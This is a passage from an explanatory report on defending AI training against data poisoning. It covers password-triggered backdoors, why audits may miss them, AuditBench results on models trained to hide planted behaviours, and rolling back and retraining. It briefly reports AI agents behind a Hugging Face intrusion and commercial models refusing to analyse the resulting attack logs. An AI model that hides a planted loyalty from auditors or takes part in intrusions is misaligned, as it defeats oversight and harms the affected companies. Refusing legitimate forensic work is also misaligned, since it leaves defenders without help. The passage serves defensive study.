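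Plan B closes that route, but Forethought expects it to be insufficient in the end. An attacker could insert unrecorded data, which the company could neither filter nor search for clues. The attacker could also choose any password as the trigger, and an auditor without the data would have to find it from the model alone. If the password were four words chosen at random from a list of 10,000, there would be 10 quadrillion possibilities, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 300 years. Examining the model's internal activity might be faster, but Forethought considers it an open question whether this can reliably reveal a disloyal model when the auditor doesn't have the password.

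An attacker who can practise against the company's audits is even harder to catch. Models may also get better at concealing information. Forethought thinks current audits could probably detect a loyalty that needs no password, but that this may change as models become more capable.

These are reasons to expect audits to fall short, but they aren't evidence that audits will. The argument is strongest for backdoors triggered by an arbitrary password and weaker for general slants, which show up in ordinary use and give auditors much more to find.

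Plan A has gaps too. Tracking shows where an example came from, but a tampered example can look harmless to everyone who reads it, as those in *Phantom Transfer* did. Forethought is particularly worried about an attacker who can examine a model during training and generate innocent-looking data to influence it. It suggests that companies check the provenance of data generated at that stage before accepting it. Forethought considers Plan A the better protection but assigns more research to Plan B, because companies are most likely to rely on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within a few years.

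### How well audits find hidden behaviour

As described earlier, audits of *Phantom Transfer* models often detected that something was wrong but rarely identified what. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing more broadly in *AuditBench*. Building on work by Marks and colleagues (2025), they planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and secret geopolitical loyalties, in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B and trained the models not to confess.

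An automated investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of audits. With the best extra tool, another language model wrote many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, and the success rate rose to 58.0 percent. The same technique did no better than chat when a second model didn't write the openings.

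Success depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits on models that had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Alignment data is more like example conversations than descriptive documents, so the weaker results are more relevant to tampering with it.

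Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity helped with some of the document-trained models, but did worse overall than the best questioning tools. One tool meant to make models more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3 percent.

The investigator also found different behaviours with different tools. Using chat alone, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. With transcripts from Petri, the automated questioning tool, it found deference in 41 audits and animal welfare in 37. A developer should therefore use several tools, even if one performs best on average.

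These results may understate what a serious audit can do, since a stronger investigator with more time would probably find more. In other ways the tests were easier than a real audit, because the investigator knew there was something to find. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how many false alarms an audit would raise. The behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues describe appear in many replies or in particular contexts, so the results don't show how well auditors would find one triggered by an arbitrary password.

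Records of the training data can make even a vague audit result useful. If an auditor guesses that a model favours one brand of painkiller, the developer can search the logged labels for that brand and see who supplied them.

### Tracing, rolling back and retraining

Suppose a search finds 100 suspicious labels from four annotator accounts, all paid into the same bank account, and those annotators have labelled 6,000 pairs in total. The developer should quarantine all 6,000, since the other 5,900 may include tampering that nobody has noticed. Other annotators can then relabel the pairs, which preserves the prompts and answers.

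The signed log should show when the first of those labels entered training, and the developer can return to the last model saved before that date. If the log doesn't reveal the source, the developer can search the saved models for the point where the bad behaviour first appeared. With 32 models in date order, the developer tests one near the middle, then keeps halving the range. Five tests are enough, as long as they reliably provoke the behaviour and it persisted once it appeared.

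Retraining from that point without the suspect data is safer than training the affected model further on clean data, which may deactivate a backdoor without removing it, as Sanderson and colleagues inferred. If the tampering entered with the preference pairs, the developer has to repeat only part of alignment, but if it entered in pretraining, a complete rollback may mean repeating the most expensive stage.

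The developer also has to trace everything that the affected model influenced. That model may have written example answers for another dataset, scored preference pairs or served as the starting point for other models. When OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, it also stopped training and running models derived from it. OpenAI was responding to the model's behaviour, but recovering from poisoned data requires the same record of which models came from which.

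Retraining achieves little if the attacker can get back in. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. It also used language models to analyse more than 17,000 logged actions within hours, which it says would usually take days. Commercial models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so the company used an open model on its own machines. Investigators of poisoned data could have the same problem when the examples contain harmful requests, so they should choose and test a suitable model in advance.

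Before releasing the retrained model, the developer should repeat the test that exposed the original behaviour. If it knows the trigger, it should also try variations, since the models that Fu and colleagues poisoned responded to years that were not in the training data.
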